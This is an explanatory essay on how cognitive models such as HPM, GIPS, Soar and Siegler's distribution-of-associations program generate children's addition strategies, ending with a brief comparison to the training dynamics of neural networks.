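# How cognitive models generate strategies from learning and memory, and whether the approach extends to neural networks

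## Children's addition strategies, and two ways to explain them

A cognitive model is an account, usually a computer program, of the mental steps a person takes to do a task. Many such models concern simple arithmetic, where people have several strategies, or procedures for reaching an answer, for the same problem. A person's repertoire is the set of strategies they use for one kind of problem, together with how often they use each one.

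Psychologists can explain a repertoire of strategies in two ways. They can watch people closely, then list and count the strategies they use. Or they can build a model whose rules of learning and memory produce the strategies, or at least the mix of them. This second approach is called generative explanation, a term unrelated to generative AI. Most of the early work on it tried to explain how young children add small numbers.

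### One sum, four strategies

Suppose that a five-year-old has to work out 2 + 5. Over a few weeks she may do it in all of these ways:

| Strategy | What she says and does | Counting steps | Steps for m + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | "1, 2" (raising two fingers), "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" (raising five more), "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" (counting all the raised fingers) | 14 | 2(m + n) |
| Shortcut-sum | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7", raising one finger with each word | 7 | m + n |
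| Min | "5", then "6, 7" | 2 | the smaller of m and n |
| Retrieval | "7", from memory | 0 | 0 |

The first three are backup strategies, which are slower and used when retrieval fails. Shortcut-sum takes half as much counting as sum but requires more attention. When a child adds 2 + 5 this way, the numbers she says after "2" are higher than the number of fingers raised on her second hand. She says "3" as she raises the first finger and has to stop at the fifth, when she says "7". Children make more errors with this strategy as the second number grows.

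For about fifteen years, psychologists believed that first and second graders simply used min, which means counting on from the larger number. If they did, solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number, and average times did. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) also asked the children how they had got each answer. The average times still fit the linear pattern, but the children described five strategies, most used at least three, and min accounted for only 36% of trials. Siegler then sorted the times by reported strategy. The smaller number explained 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where children reported using min, but always less than 40% on the other trials. So the children's reports were largely right, and the linear pattern came from averaging across different strategies.

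Individual children also mix strategies. The same first grader, given the same problem on different occasions, may count from one, count on from the larger number (the min strategy), or retrieve the answer from memory. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, contrasts this with the older view that children move through these strategies one at a time, in that order. Their choice also depends on the problem. Children use min much more on 9 + 1, where it takes a tenth as many counts as a single count from one, than on 5 + 5, where it takes half as many.

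### The study that later models try to reproduce

To learn where min comes from, researchers need to observe a child's first use of it. Siegler and Jenkins (1989), in *How Children Discover New Strategies*, set out to identify the exact trial on which this happened. They used the microgenetic method, in which researchers observe individual children through the whole period of a change, sample often relative to how fast the change is happening, and analyse the record trial by trial (*The microgenetic method*, 1991).

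The children were four and five years old. Their preschool taught the sum strategy, and a pretest had screened out any child who already showed signs of knowing min. According to Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, the experimenters saw eight children over eleven weeks and gave them about fifteen spoken problems a week. After each problem they asked the child how she had got the answer and told her whether it was right, with a gold star if it was. They classified every trial from the videotape and the child's own account. (Siegler's 1988 progress report, written while the study was running, has nine children and about thirty sessions of seven problems, so the figures shift a little between accounts.)

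All eight children started using shortcut-sum, generally early on, and seven went on to use min without being taught it. The usual order is therefore sum, shortcut-sum, then min, with retrieval gradually becoming more common over the same period.

Accounts differ on whether children go through an intermediate step of counting on from whichever number comes first ("2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7" for 2 + 5). Giles, Perfors and Mollica's *Rational cascades in strategy discovery* presents this as a regular stage between shortcut-sum and min, and credits the sequence to Siegler and Jenkins. But Jones and VanLehn counted only six trials with this strategy in the whole study, all from one child who had already discovered min. This is weak evidence for a stage, and a model that must pass through it to reach min predicts behavior that most of these children did not show.

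Modellers have had more trouble explaining two negative findings than explaining the order. One is that children did not make their discoveries because they were stuck. Many theories of learning rely on an impasse, where the learner has a goal but knows no step that would reach it. Siegler and Jenkins looked for impasses and found none. The children were slower than usual on the discovery trial and on the problems just before it, which might suggest a struggle, but their error rates gave no sign that these problems were hard. Some children had earlier solved the same problem correctly by an older method.

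The other is that no child adopted a wrong strategy. Children miscounted, but none took up a procedure that would give a wrong answer even when carried out perfectly, such as counting the first number twice and ignoring the second. This is odd if children find new strategies by trying out changes at random, because most random changes to the sum procedure would break it. The gold stars cannot fully explain this, because feedback can discourage a bad procedure only after a child has tried it, and the experimenters found no such attempts on the tapes.

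From the eighth week, the experimenters added "challenge" problems, such as 2 + 23, which are hard to solve by counting from one but easy with min. According to Siegler's progress report, children who already knew min increased their use of it from 15% to 65% of counting trials within two sessions, and the increase lasted when ordinary problems returned.

It is less clear whether the challenge problems also helped children discover min. The progress report said they did, but Jones and VanLehn say no child first used min on a challenge problem. Yet the list of discovery problems they quote from the book includes 1 + 24, along with five small sums such as 4 + 1. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, report that 71% of discoveries came on small problems and 14.5% each on larger and challenge problems, which for seven children works out to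 five, one and one. So one child probably did discover min on a challenge problem, but one child is too few to show whether these problems helped.

Grupe and Bray's own study, which followed 27 kindergartners over twelve weeks, gives slightly more support to the idea that harder problems help children discover min. Children first used min equally often on small, larger and challenge problems, although half of all the problems were small. Discovery was therefore about twice as likely per problem on the harder kinds. These children were older, with a mean age of 6.1, and they met challenge problems from the first session. Together, the two studies suggest that hard problems may speed up the discovery of min but that children do not need them.

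New strategies also spread slowly. Some children could explain min the first time they used it, and one called it a "smart answer". Others denied having used it, although the tape showed that they had. The children who seemed aware of their discovery later used min on about 60% of their counting trials, while the others used it on fewer than 10%.

Averaged over the eight children, the share of sum falls while the shares of min and retrieval rise. Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, note that at no point did the children use a single strategy for every problem. Psychologists call this pattern "overlapping waves". Each strategy has its own curve of use over time, and learning changes the heights of existing curves as well as adding new ones. A model of the study therefore has to reproduce how the shares change over time, which is harder than reproducing the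 order in which the strategies appear.

### Rules and associations

Models of these data draw on two main kinds of machinery. The first is the production rule, an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A production system is a program made of such rules, together with a working memory that holds the current state of the problem. On each cycle the program finds the rules whose conditions match the working memory, picks one, carries it out, and looks again. Three rules are enough for min:

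1. If the goal is to add two numbers and no count has begun, say the larger number and remember the smaller one as the steps left.
2. If there are steps left, say the next number and take one off the steps left.
3. If no steps are left, give the last number said as the answer.

On 2 + 5, the first rule produces "5" with two steps left. The second applies twice, producing "6" and "7", and the third gives seven as the answer. If "larger" is changed to "first" and "smaller" to "second" in the first rule, the program instead produces "2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7". Production systems appeal to people who study discovery largely because a small edit to one rule can amount to a new strategy, so a program that edits its own rules could in principle invent one. They are also used in Cognitive Tutors, a widely used family of teaching programs, whose rule-based models Aleven (2010) describes as essentially simulations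 of student thinking.

The other kind of machinery is associative memory, which stores links of varying strength between a problem and its possible answers, including the wrong ones. Siegler's example is 2 + 1. Its link to 3 has an associative strength of 0.80, and the links to all answers together add up to 1.00. The chance of recalling a particular answer is its share of the total:

P(recall 3) = 0.80 / 1.00 = 80%

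Each time the child states an answer, right or wrong, the link between the problem and that answer grows stronger. If she usually counts a problem correctly, the link to the right answer becomes dominant. She often miscounts problems such as 3 + 5, so several answers build up links and she may still recall a wrong one.

Procedures are naturally represented as rules and facts as associations, so a model needs some way of doing both to cover the whole table above.

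### Listing strategies or deriving them

Siegler and Jenkins sorted their trials into eight strategies, four of which involved counting. Researchers need a list like this to know what a model has to reproduce, and the reanalysis of solution times shows how badly a theory can go wrong without one. But the list doesn't explain why the children have these strategies and no others, or why the share of trials using each strategy changes as it does. It also depends on how the observer separates one strategy from another. Some children using shortcut-sum began to take the larger number first, even when it came second in the problem. Siegler and Jenkins noticed this but still coded it as shortcut-sum. Jones and VanLehn count it as a separate strategy, "shortcut-min", and treat it as a step toward min.

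A generative explanation has to actually derive the repertoire of strategies, and models differ a good deal in how much of it they derive. A model might produce three things.

The modeller specifies the strategies and the strengths of the memories, and the model then predicts how often each strategy appears. For example, if recall succeeds on six attempts in ten at 2 + 5 and the model counts whenever recall fails, it predicts 60% retrieval and 40% counting. This is a real prediction, but it depends on the strengths the modeller chose.

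*How the choice is learned.* The model starts with the strategies and little else, and practice sets the strengths, so the mix of strategies changes over time without further help. In his 1988 simulation, for example, Siegler supplied counting from one, min and retrieval, and the program learned from its own speed and accuracy when to use each. He acknowledged that its most conspicuous gap was that it didn't explain where new strategies come from.

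Some models try to explain how new strategies arise. A model of this sort starts with the sum strategy, and perhaps some retrieval, and develops the min strategy from there. The best-known attempt is SCADS, a simulation that Shrager and Siegler published in 1998.

Even a model that invents strategies has supplied parts, which the modeller writes by hand. These may be whole strategies, primitive actions such as "say the next number", or a filter that rejects bad proposals. Every model needs some supplied parts, and children do not start from nothing either. The important question is how much of the result these parts already contain. A modeller who includes the action "start from the larger number" has already supplied half of the min strategy. A filter that rejects every faulty procedure reproduces the absence of wrong strategies, but the filter itself then needs explaining, which is Hansen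 and colleagues' complaint about SCADS.

The same questions therefore apply to every model of addition, however it works. Which parts did the modeller write in? Which of the three things did the model then produce? Does its behaviour match the children's, including the gradual changes in how often they use each strategy, the jump after the challenge problems and the absence of wrong strategies?

A similar contrast arises with neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. In each step, the network produces an answer to an example, and the training program measures the error and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Researchers can save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. These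 are rather like Siegler and Jenkins's weekly tapes, except that a researcher can go back to any checkpoint and give it as many new problems as she likes. Nobody writes a procedure for addition into such a network, yet procedures of some kind form in it, and since 2024 researchers have been cataloguing the heuristics by which a language model does arithmetic. Such a catalogue is a list, like the list of children's strategies. To derive it, a researcher would have to start from the supplied parts (the network's design, its training examples and the rule for adjusting the weights) and show from the training dynamics, meaning how behaviour and internal parts change during training, why those heuristics formed and others did not.

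## 1983 to 1994: rule systems that build new procedures

A production system can develop a procedure that its programmer never wrote, either when several small rules combine to produce behaviour that none of them describes, or when the program adds to and edits its own rules. AI researchers tried combining rules first, on puzzles.

### One program that behaves like many methods

The "weak methods" are general search techniques that need little knowledge of the task. Hill climbing takes whichever move improves the position. Means-ends analysis looks for a move that reduces some difference between the current state and the goal. Depth-first search follows one line of moves as far as it goes before backing up. Programmers usually wrote each method as a separate piece of code and had the program choose among them. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed a single way of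 organising knowledge that would produce the behaviour of each of them, depending on the program's knowledge of the task.

Their approach became part of Soar, a general problem-solving program built on production rules. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) work through an example from the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one blank square to reach a target arrangement. The 6 starts directly above the blank square and belongs in that square.

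1. Three moves are possible, and no rule prefers any of them. Soar treats this tie as an impasse and sets up a subgoal of choosing a move.
2. General rules for ties try out each move temporarily.
3. A rule about the puzzle scores the result: 1 if the moved tile lands in its proper place, −1 if it leaves its proper place, and 0 if it was out of place before and after.
4. Sliding the 6 down scores 1 and the other two moves score less, so Soar slides the 6 down and starts again from the new position.

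This is the version of hill climbing that compares all the available moves and takes the best. But Soar has no rule that names hill climbing or sets out its steps. If the programmer removes the scoring rule, Soar can recognise only the finished puzzle, and the same program does a depth-first search. If the programmer instead gives Soar the knowledge that an opponent makes every other move, it does a minimax search, the standard method for two-player games. Minimax assumes that the opponent will reply with the move that is worst for the player.

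Laird and colleagues supplied the legal moves, the target, the scoring rule and 52 general rules for situations such as ties. None of this was designed for addition, and they said they had not yet developed Soar as a psychological theory. Still, the puzzle shows how one set of rules can produce a repertoire of strategies when combined with different knowledge.

Soar also writes new rules, by a process called chunking. When it resolves an impasse, it stores the result as a production rule whose conditions are the facts it used to reach that result. For example, after working out that sliding the 6 down scores 1, it stores a rule that gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile in its correct place. The rule applies to any tile because the reasoning didn't depend on the tile's number. On one puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions with learning switched off, 15 while learning for the first time,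 and 10 on a repeat. Practicing on a different puzzle first reduced the number of positions from 20 to 16.

Chunking seems a poor way to get from the sum strategy to min, though, because it stores the results of work that the program can already do. If a program adds 2 + 5 by counting everything and then stores the result, its new rule retrieves "7" the next time. Jones and VanLehn (1994) argue more broadly, in *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies*, that sum and min differ so intricately in structure that the transition would be difficult, if not impossible, through standard "symbol-level" learning. This kind of learning makes existing knowledge quicker to use, without adding anything that the knowledge did not already imply, which would be "knowledge-level" learning.

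### HPM: removing wasted work

Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 that a theory of child development could have two parts: one program that performs as a child does at a given stage, and another that governs the transitions between stages. Gary Jones (1998), in *Testing mechanisms of development within a computational framework*, quotes this passage and describes the field it outlines as still in its infancy. For addition, the best early example is HPM, which Neches published in 1987. Its performance program is the sum strategy, and its learning program is a small set of heuristics for editing procedures.

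HPM keeps a complete trace of its own processing, and its heuristics constantly check this trace for ways to save work. Jones and VanLehn quote one heuristic that removes any part of a procedure whose result no other part has used by the time the procedure finishes. They report that this heuristic and two others were enough to turn sum into min.

A simplified example shows how such edits could turn sum into min. When a child adds 2 + 5 by sum, her final count of all the fingers starts by repeating the "1, 2" from the first hand. If the program starts the final count from 2 instead, nothing uses the fingers raised for the 2, so the heuristic removes the count that raised them. The program then counts on from the first number. This takes five more steps on 2 + 5 but only two on 5 + 2, so an edit that selects the order with fewer steps produces min.

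The heuristic that Jones and VanLehn quote contains nothing about numbers or fingers and could apply to any procedure with steps and results. Neches supplied the sum strategy, the trace and the heuristics, but he did not write the min strategy into the program. By the standard of the previous section, HPM derives a new strategy.

HPM necessarily passes through two transitional strategies on the way to min. One, counting on from the first number, was very rare among the children Siegler and Jenkins studied, and the other did not appear in their data at all. HPM therefore seems to reach the right final strategy by a route that children do not take.

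Jones and VanLehn also object to HPM storing everything it tried, including the dead ends, indefinitely. Neches himself asked how people could have such detailed access to their own processing when their ability to report it is limited. This problem is less damaging than the missing strategy, since people may use information they cannot report, as the children who denied using min perhaps did.

### GIPS: learning when to stop counting

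Jones and VanLehn built GIPS, the General Inductive Problem Solver, to discover the min strategy the way children do and with less memory. GIPS uses means-ends analysis. Each possible action, called an operator, has preconditions, and if one of them is not yet true, GIPS makes it a subgoal. They described addition with sixteen operators, such as assigning a number to a hand, raising a finger and saying the next number. Most of the discovery depends on the two operators that end the counts on the left and right hands.

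GIPS learns which features of a situation go with success. It gives each feature two values: sufficiency, which multiplies the score when the feature is present, and necessity, which multiplies it when the feature is absent. The score for an operator is:

score = prior odds × sufficiency of each feature present × necessity of each feature absent

Every operator has two sets of these values. GIPS uses one set to score the operators and picks the one with the highest score. It uses the other set to score whether the chosen operator is ready to run. If this second score is above 1, GIPS tries the operator at once, even if some preconditions are not true. If it is below 1, GIPS works on the missing preconditions first.

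In this example with invented numbers, GIPS is counting out the 2 in 2 + 5 on its left hand, and the prior odds that it can end the count are 0.25. "Two fingers are raised" has a sufficiency of 6. "The spoken count is 2" has a sufficiency of 3 and a necessity of 0.5.

- Two fingers are up and GIPS has said "2": 0.25 × 6 × 3 = 4.5, so it ends the count.
- Two fingers are up but GIPS has not yet said "2": 0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it carries on.
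- After more practice, the sufficiency of the raised fingers has grown to 10. In the same situation the score is now 0.25 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.25, so GIPS tries to end the count early.

GIPS cannot observe whether an attempt worked, so it prompts the user for the result. If the attempt succeeded, GIPS deletes any precondition that was false at the time, since the operator worked without it. It adds preconditions much more slowly, and only when a feature's sufficiency has passed a threshold.

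The preconditions for ending the left-hand count change as follows. At every stage, GIPS must also be counting and raising fingers on the left hand, and that hand must have an assigned number.

| Stage | What else must equal the assigned number | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The spoken count | Sum |
| After practice | The spoken count and the number of raised fingers | Sum, with no visible change |
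| After ending a count early | The number of raised fingers | Shortcut-sum |
| After ending a count with no fingers raised | Nothing | Counting on from the left-hand number |

Deleting one precondition changes GIPS's procedure from sum to shortcut-sum. In the sum strategy, GIPS uses the spoken count to decide when it has finished a hand, so it resets the count to zero before starting the other hand. The reset also marks the first hand as uncounted, so GIPS later has to count all the fingers again. Once the spoken count is no longer a precondition, GIPS doesn't reset it. The count continues from the left hand to the right, and GIPS doesn't need to recount the fingers.

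GIPS then learns to put the larger number on its left hand, which gives the strategy Jones and VanLehn call shortcut-min. They suppose that the mismatch between spoken numbers and raised fingers on the second hand causes mistakes in shortcut-sum, so they made GIPS fail some of the time when it counted the larger number on its right hand. These failures lowered the score for that arrangement, and GIPS came to select the other one.

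Finally, GIPS tries to end the left-hand count before raising any fingers. This works because GIPS can start from the number assigned to that hand. It also tries to end the right-hand count early, but this gives a wrong answer, so it keeps that count. When the larger number is assigned to the left hand, the result is the min strategy.

### Whether discovery needs an impasse

VanLehn's earlier *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven learning* took the opposite view, that a learner who gets stuck works out a new subprocedure and inserts it into the old procedure where the impasse occurred. Soar also learns from impasses. But a child who can already add using the sum strategy is not stuck, and GIPS shows how such a child could still change. GIPS adjusts its scores with every problem until it tries a familiar step a little earlier than before.

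Siegler and Jenkins suggested that both views could be right about different kinds of change. Changes that lead to different answers might usually come from impasses, while changes that make a procedure quicker or more elegant might usually come from something else. The move from the sum strategy to the min strategy is of the second kind, since both give the right answer.

Jones and VanLehn note that the exact definition of an impasse varies with the program, and how strongly the children's data count against impasses depends on that definition. In Soar, a tie between two acceptable moves is an impasse, so a child who briefly hesitates between two good ways of counting would be at an impasse without making any errors. The low error rates on discovery problems are good evidence that children were not failing at those problems, but weaker evidence that they never hesitated.

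The children were slower just before and during their discoveries, which GIPS's learning rule does not obviously predict, though a more deliberate process might. In *Rule acquisition events in the discovery of problem-solving strategies*, VanLehn analysed one person's spoken record line by line as she discovered strategies for a problem. His model explained 96% of the lines, and it confined her learning to eleven episodes in which she left the problem aside for a while to improve her strategy. She was only one person and may not have learned as a preschooler does, but her record suggests that some discoveries involve stopping to think, which GIPS never does. GIPS shows that a program can find min without an impasse, but it remains open whether children find it in the same way.

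### How closely GIPS matches the children

Jones and VanLehn claim that GIPS produces all of the transitional strategies that children showed and no others. It clearly improves on HPM, because shortcut-sum, which all eight children used, is a necessary step in GIPS, and it does not produce the HPM strategy that no child used. GIPS can also count on from the first number, if it learns to skip the left-hand fingers before it learns which number to put there.

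GIPS matches the children's behavior less well on timing. In GIPS, counting on from the first number comes before min, but the only child who used this strategy had already discovered min. Jones and VanLehn mention this timing as evidence against HPM. It is also evidence against their own explanation, though weaker, because GIPS can reach min without that strategy.

It also matters how much of min they supplied. They identify three differences between sum and min, and GIPS did not learn all of them unaided:

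- *Saying one number instead of counting it out.* GIPS learned this from its own successes, given feedback on each attempt.
- *Starting with the larger number.* GIPS learned this from failures that Jones and VanLehn put in by hand, on the strength of their conjecture about the mismatch.
- *Counting the second number and the total at the same time.* This depends on a habit of saying the next number whenever a finger goes up. Jones and VanLehn say that GIPS could have learned the habit, but they supplied it to save time.

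The learning rule comes from STAGGER, an earlier program that learns concepts from examples, and was not made for addition. But the sixteen operators are specific to counting on fingers, and Jones and VanLehn set their starting values so that GIPS would begin with the sum strategy.

GIPS has no built-in understanding of addition either. Jones and VanLehn compare its starting procedure to a song that has to be sung the right way. They conclude that children could avoid wrong strategies without innately understanding the principles of addition, as long as someone tells them when they go wrong. But GIPS gets more help than the children, who heard whether their final answer was right. It is told whether ending a count at a particular moment would still let it solve the problem, so it can try a bad step, find out that the step fails, and go back to its usual method. Unless children could make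 that check themselves, their bad attempts should have shown up on the tapes. SCADS, a later model, includes such a check.

GIPS is least complete as an account of how often children use each strategy. Jones and VanLehn expected its probabilistic scores to produce a gradual shift toward min. They argued that challenge problems such as 2 + 23 would speed up the shift, because a large number makes errors likely in shortcut-sum but not in min. They did not simulate either effect. GIPS also cannot explain why children who were aware of their discovery went on to use min more, because it has no mechanism for distinguishing strategies it could describe from those it could not. Jones and VanLehn wrote that they would have to add several memory-based strategies to model the gradual shift properly.

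## 1984 to 1988: one memory that decides between recalling and counting

HPM and GIPS show how a child could come to count on from the larger number. They explain much less about why she counts to solve one problem and remembers the answer to the next. Siegler and Jeff Shrager had addressed this question ten years before GIPS, in *Strategy Choices in Addition and Subtraction* (1984). Their program first searches its memory for the answer, and it counts if nothing it finds is strong enough. It does not judge how hard the problem is before deciding whether to count.

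### Sampling, checking and counting

Psychologists call this the distribution-of-associations model, because each problem's associative strength is distributed over several possible answers. The program has two strategies, retrieval and counting on fingers. Given a problem, it does the following:

1. It sets a confidence criterion at random. This is the strength that a remembered answer must exceed before the program will state it.
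2. It samples one answer from memory. The chance of sampling an answer is its share of the problem's total strength.
3. If the answer's strength exceeds the criterion, the program states it.
4. If not, the program samples again, up to a limit on the number of attempts.
5. If no answer has passed by then, it counts and states the result.
6. Whichever way it got there, it strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it stated.

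Because the criterion is random, the program can recall the answer to 2 + 5 one day and count it out the next without any change in its memory. With a criterion fixed at 0.5, it would always count on problems whose strongest answer fell below 0.5, whereas children sometimes recall and sometimes count on the same problem.

In step 6, the 1984 model strengthens correct answers more than incorrect ones, by a factor of two according to Davies's (1999) summary of a thesis on arithmetic by Lebiere. The model therefore needs some signal that an answer was right, as a child might get from a parent or teacher.

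### A peaked problem and a flat one

Siegler calls a problem's associations "peaked" when most of the strength belongs to one answer and "flat" when several answers share it. The problem 2 + 1 is peaked, with 0.80 of its strength on the right answer, and 3 + 5 is flat. The calculation below uses invented values for the other strengths. It assumes that each problem's strengths add up to 1, that the program gets one attempt at recall, and that the criterion is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

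Take an answer with strength s. The program samples it with probability s, and the criterion falls below s with probability s, so the program states it with probability s². Adding this up over all the answers gives the chance that the program states anything from memory:

P(states a recalled answer) = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

For 2 + 1, this is 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. For 3 + 5, it is 0.30² + 2 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.15² = 0.215.

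| | 2 + 1 (peaked) | 3 + 5 (flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the right answer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Strengths of the wrong answers | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Trials on which the program states a recalled answer | 65% | 21.5% |
| Trials on which it counts | 35% | 78.5% |
| Recalled answers that are correct | 0.64 / 0.65 = 98% | 0.09 / 0.215 = 42% |

The criterion also makes recall more accurate. If the program stated whatever answer it sampled, it would be right 80% of the time on 2 + 1 and 30% of the time on 3 + 5. Weak answers rarely meet the criterion, so the answers it does recall are right 98% and 42% of the time.

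Allowing more attempts raises these rates only moderately. If the program keeps the same criterion and may sample twice, it states a recalled answer on 77% of trials for 2 + 1 and 25% for 3 + 5. Even with unlimited attempts, the rates reach only 80% and 30%, because on some trials the criterion is higher than the strength of the strongest answer, so no answer can meet it.

Accounts of the sampling rule differ. In Siegler's 1988 description, the program samples an answer and then checks its strength. Hansen and colleagues, citing the 1984 chapter, describe a program that compares every answer with the criterion and picks at random among those that pass. With the strengths above, their version states a recalled answer on 30% of trials for the flat problem, and 49% of those answers are correct, compared with 80% and 95% for the other problem. Under both rules, the program counts far more often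 on the flat problem and makes more mistakes when it does recall an answer, so the main result doesn't depend on which description is accurate.

The criterion could also explain why some children count when they know the answer. If the criterion always falls between 0.5 and 1, the program recalls 2 + 1 on only 48% of trials, with the same strengths as before. Siegler's *Selected Publications from 1976 to 1995* lists a 1988 paper on "good students, not-so-good students, and perfectionists", and a child with peaked associations and a high criterion would fit the perfectionist label.

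### Why hard problems get more counting

Children do count more often when they find a problem hard. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's work, shows a strong positive correlation between how many errors a problem produces and how often children use a visible strategy to solve it, such as counting on their fingers. Four- and five-year-olds usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 and usually counted to solve 4 + 3.

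In the model, flat associations cause both the errors and the counting. They make a wrong answer more likely to come up and make it less likely that any answer will pass the criterion. The program can therefore count on a hard problem, such as 3 + 5, without having to represent that it is hard.

The associations for 3 + 5 are flatter mainly because children miscount it more often. Suppose a child counts from one to the total and slips on one count in twenty. She gets 2 + 1 right with probability 0.95³, or 86%, and 3 + 5 right with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

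Combining these figures with the table shows how well the mixture serves her:

- On 2 + 1, she is right 94% of the time. She would be right 86% of the time if she always counted and 80% if she always stated the first answer that came to mind.
- On 3 + 5, she is right 61% of the time, compared with 66% for always counting and 30% for always stating the first answer.

On the easy problem she gains accuracy and saves work, and on the hard one she loses about five points of accuracy but skips the count on a fifth of trials. This is a sensible way to divide the problems, though she has never compared the two strategies.

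### How practice changes the mix

At first, most of the program's associations are weak, so it counts often. As the right answers gain strength, they start to pass the criterion, and the program counts less. Siegler notes the irony that the more accurately a child uses her backup strategies, the sooner she stops using them. Because counting puts the right answers into memory, a teacher who stopped children from using their fingers too early could slow their learning of the answers.

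The same process lets the program recover from early errors. In Siegler's multiplication simulation, the program gave wrong answers to 8 × 9 on eight of its first ten tries. By the end of the learning phase it was right 99% of the time, because its backup strategy had produced 72 more often than any other number.

An invented example shows why an early mistake need not last. Suppose a wrong answer has a strength of 0.40, the right answer has 0.20, and four others have 0.10 each. With one attempt at recall, the program states a remembered answer on 24% of trials and resorts to counting for the other 76%. If it counts correctly 70% of the time, the right answer makes up 57% of everything it states. The leading wrong answer makes up at most 39%, even if every miscount produces it. The right answer therefore gains strength faster than the wrong one, though it started with half as much.

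But this recovery depends on the wrong answer being weak enough in memory that the program still counts often. If the wrong answer had a strength of 0.90 and the right one 0.10, the program would state the wrong answer from memory on 81% of trials and count on only 18%. The right answer would make up about 14% of all the answers it gave, and even doubling the gain for correct answers would not let it catch up. A child in that position would need something the procedure doesn't include, such as a teacher telling her to count again.

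### Errors, times and other kinds of arithmetic

By 1988, Siegler and his colleagues had working simulations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. He reported that all three produced strategy choices, changes over time, and gains in speed and accuracy much like those of children. Because these similarities are in the overall pattern, they are stronger evidence that the programs count more often on the problems where children count more often than they are for any claim about exactly how often the programs count.

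Multiplication gives the best evidence that mistakes made while working out an answer end up in memory. Children's usual backup strategy there is repeated addition. On 8 × 4, a child may add seven or nine fours, which gives 28 or 36, or add eight fours with a small slip, which gives 33. Siegler notes that children most often make these same kinds of error when they recall answers, and that adults make them under time pressure. Adults who answer 36 haven't just added nine fours, which suggests that the error comes from memory. Meeting some problems less often might explain why children's memories for them are weaker, but not why the wrong answers match the errors of repeated addition.

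Siegler also found that third and fourth graders were more likely to recall the answer to a problem if they were good at solving it by repeated addition. He found the same relation between backup strategies and recall in addition and subtraction. This relation matches the model's prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the errors, because a problem with large numbers could be hard to work out and hard to memorise for separate reasons.

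The same mixture of recall and counting determines the solution times. If an attempt at recall takes two seconds and each count takes one, the percentages in the table give average times of about 3 seconds for 2 + 1 and about 8 seconds for 3 + 5, even though a successful recall takes two seconds on both. The averages alone would suggest a single process that takes longer on larger numbers, as they did in the older studies of min.

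A child could still be judging difficulty first. If her judgements were accurate, she would also count more on hard problems, so the correlation between errors and counting fits both accounts. But the memory account needs fewer built-in parts, because the modeller does not have to add a way of judging difficulty, and it also explains the errors and the gradual move to recall.

### The 1988 version: choosing among several strategies

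The 1984 program had only one way of counting, so it could not choose between counting from one and counting on from the larger number (the min strategy). The more general version that Siegler described in 1988 adds min and no longer always tries retrieval first. It gives each strategy a strength based on its past speed and accuracy, both on that problem and across all problems, and picks each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. On a new problem, strength depends only on the record across all problems.

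If the program picks retrieval, it samples an answer and checks it against the criterion as before. If the answer fails, it picks a strategy again. Suppose that on 3 + 5 it picks min with probability 0.60, counting from one with 0.20, and retrieval with 0.20, and that retrieval succeeds 21.5% of the time. The program then answers by min on about 71% of trials, by counting from one on 24%, and by retrieval on 5%, so an observer would see much less retrieval than the program attempts.

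This version explains something that the number of counting steps cannot. Min always takes fewer counts than counting from one, yet children often count from one on 5 + 5. Siegler gave the program a higher chance of error and a longer time for each count that starts from a number other than one, because young children find that kind of counting harder. With invented error rates of 8% per count for min and 2% for counting from one, the chances of a correct answer are:

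| Problem | Min | Counting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 1 count: 92% | 10 counts: 82% |
| 5 + 5 | 5 counts: 66% | 10 counts: 82% |

The program learns these differences from its own results. It comes to use min on 9 + 1 and to count from one on 5 + 5 for a while, until it mostly retrieves the answer. It uses min most when one number is very small and the other much larger, retrieval most when both are small, and counting from one mainly when both are large. Siegler had found the same pattern for min in kindergartners, first graders and second graders.

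But the change gives up some of the simplicity of the 1984 idea, because the choice no longer depends only on the memory for answers. The program also records how well each strategy has worked on each problem, which is fairly close to recording how hard the problem is. That makes it less clear that the program has no information about difficulty, although it still has no rule that checks the numbers and labels a problem difficult. Siegler also stressed that no explicit "metacognitive" process (one that reasons about the child's own thinking) directs the program's learning.

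### What the modellers supplied

Counting is the largest part of the 1984 program that Siegler and Shrager supplied. They wrote the procedure in, and the program's errors in carrying it out then shaped everything in its memory. Rahman and Shrager (2025) note in *A Small Math Model* that the 1984 program did not learn to count, whereas their own neural-network version does.

The modellers also gave the memory an initial bias to reflect the counting that children had supposedly done before they began to add. For example, a child who has often said "2, 3, 4" may link 2 + 3 with 4. This assumption is reasonable, but it means that the modellers partly built in the program's earliest counting-like errors. The later errors are better evidence for the model because they come from its own miscounts.

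The 1984 program also has a built-in order of strategies. It always tries retrieval first and counts only after retrieval fails. The failed attempt does little harm on 2 + 23, where a child has no strong associations and soon ends up counting, but the program has to make it even on a kind of problem where retrieval has never worked. The 1988 version learns how often to try retrieval, so the model now produces a rule that previously had to be supplied.

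The model derives how often the program uses each strategy on each problem and how that changes with practice. GIPS leaves out these gradual changes. Neither version of the model derives the strategies themselves, which is the gap that Siegler acknowledged.

In the 1988 version, Siegler gave each new strategy "novelty points", a temporary addition to its strength, because the program would otherwise hardly ever choose a strategy with no record of success. The points fade as the program gains experience with the strategy. They could help explain how a new strategy gets its first trials, but the strategy has to come from some other process first.

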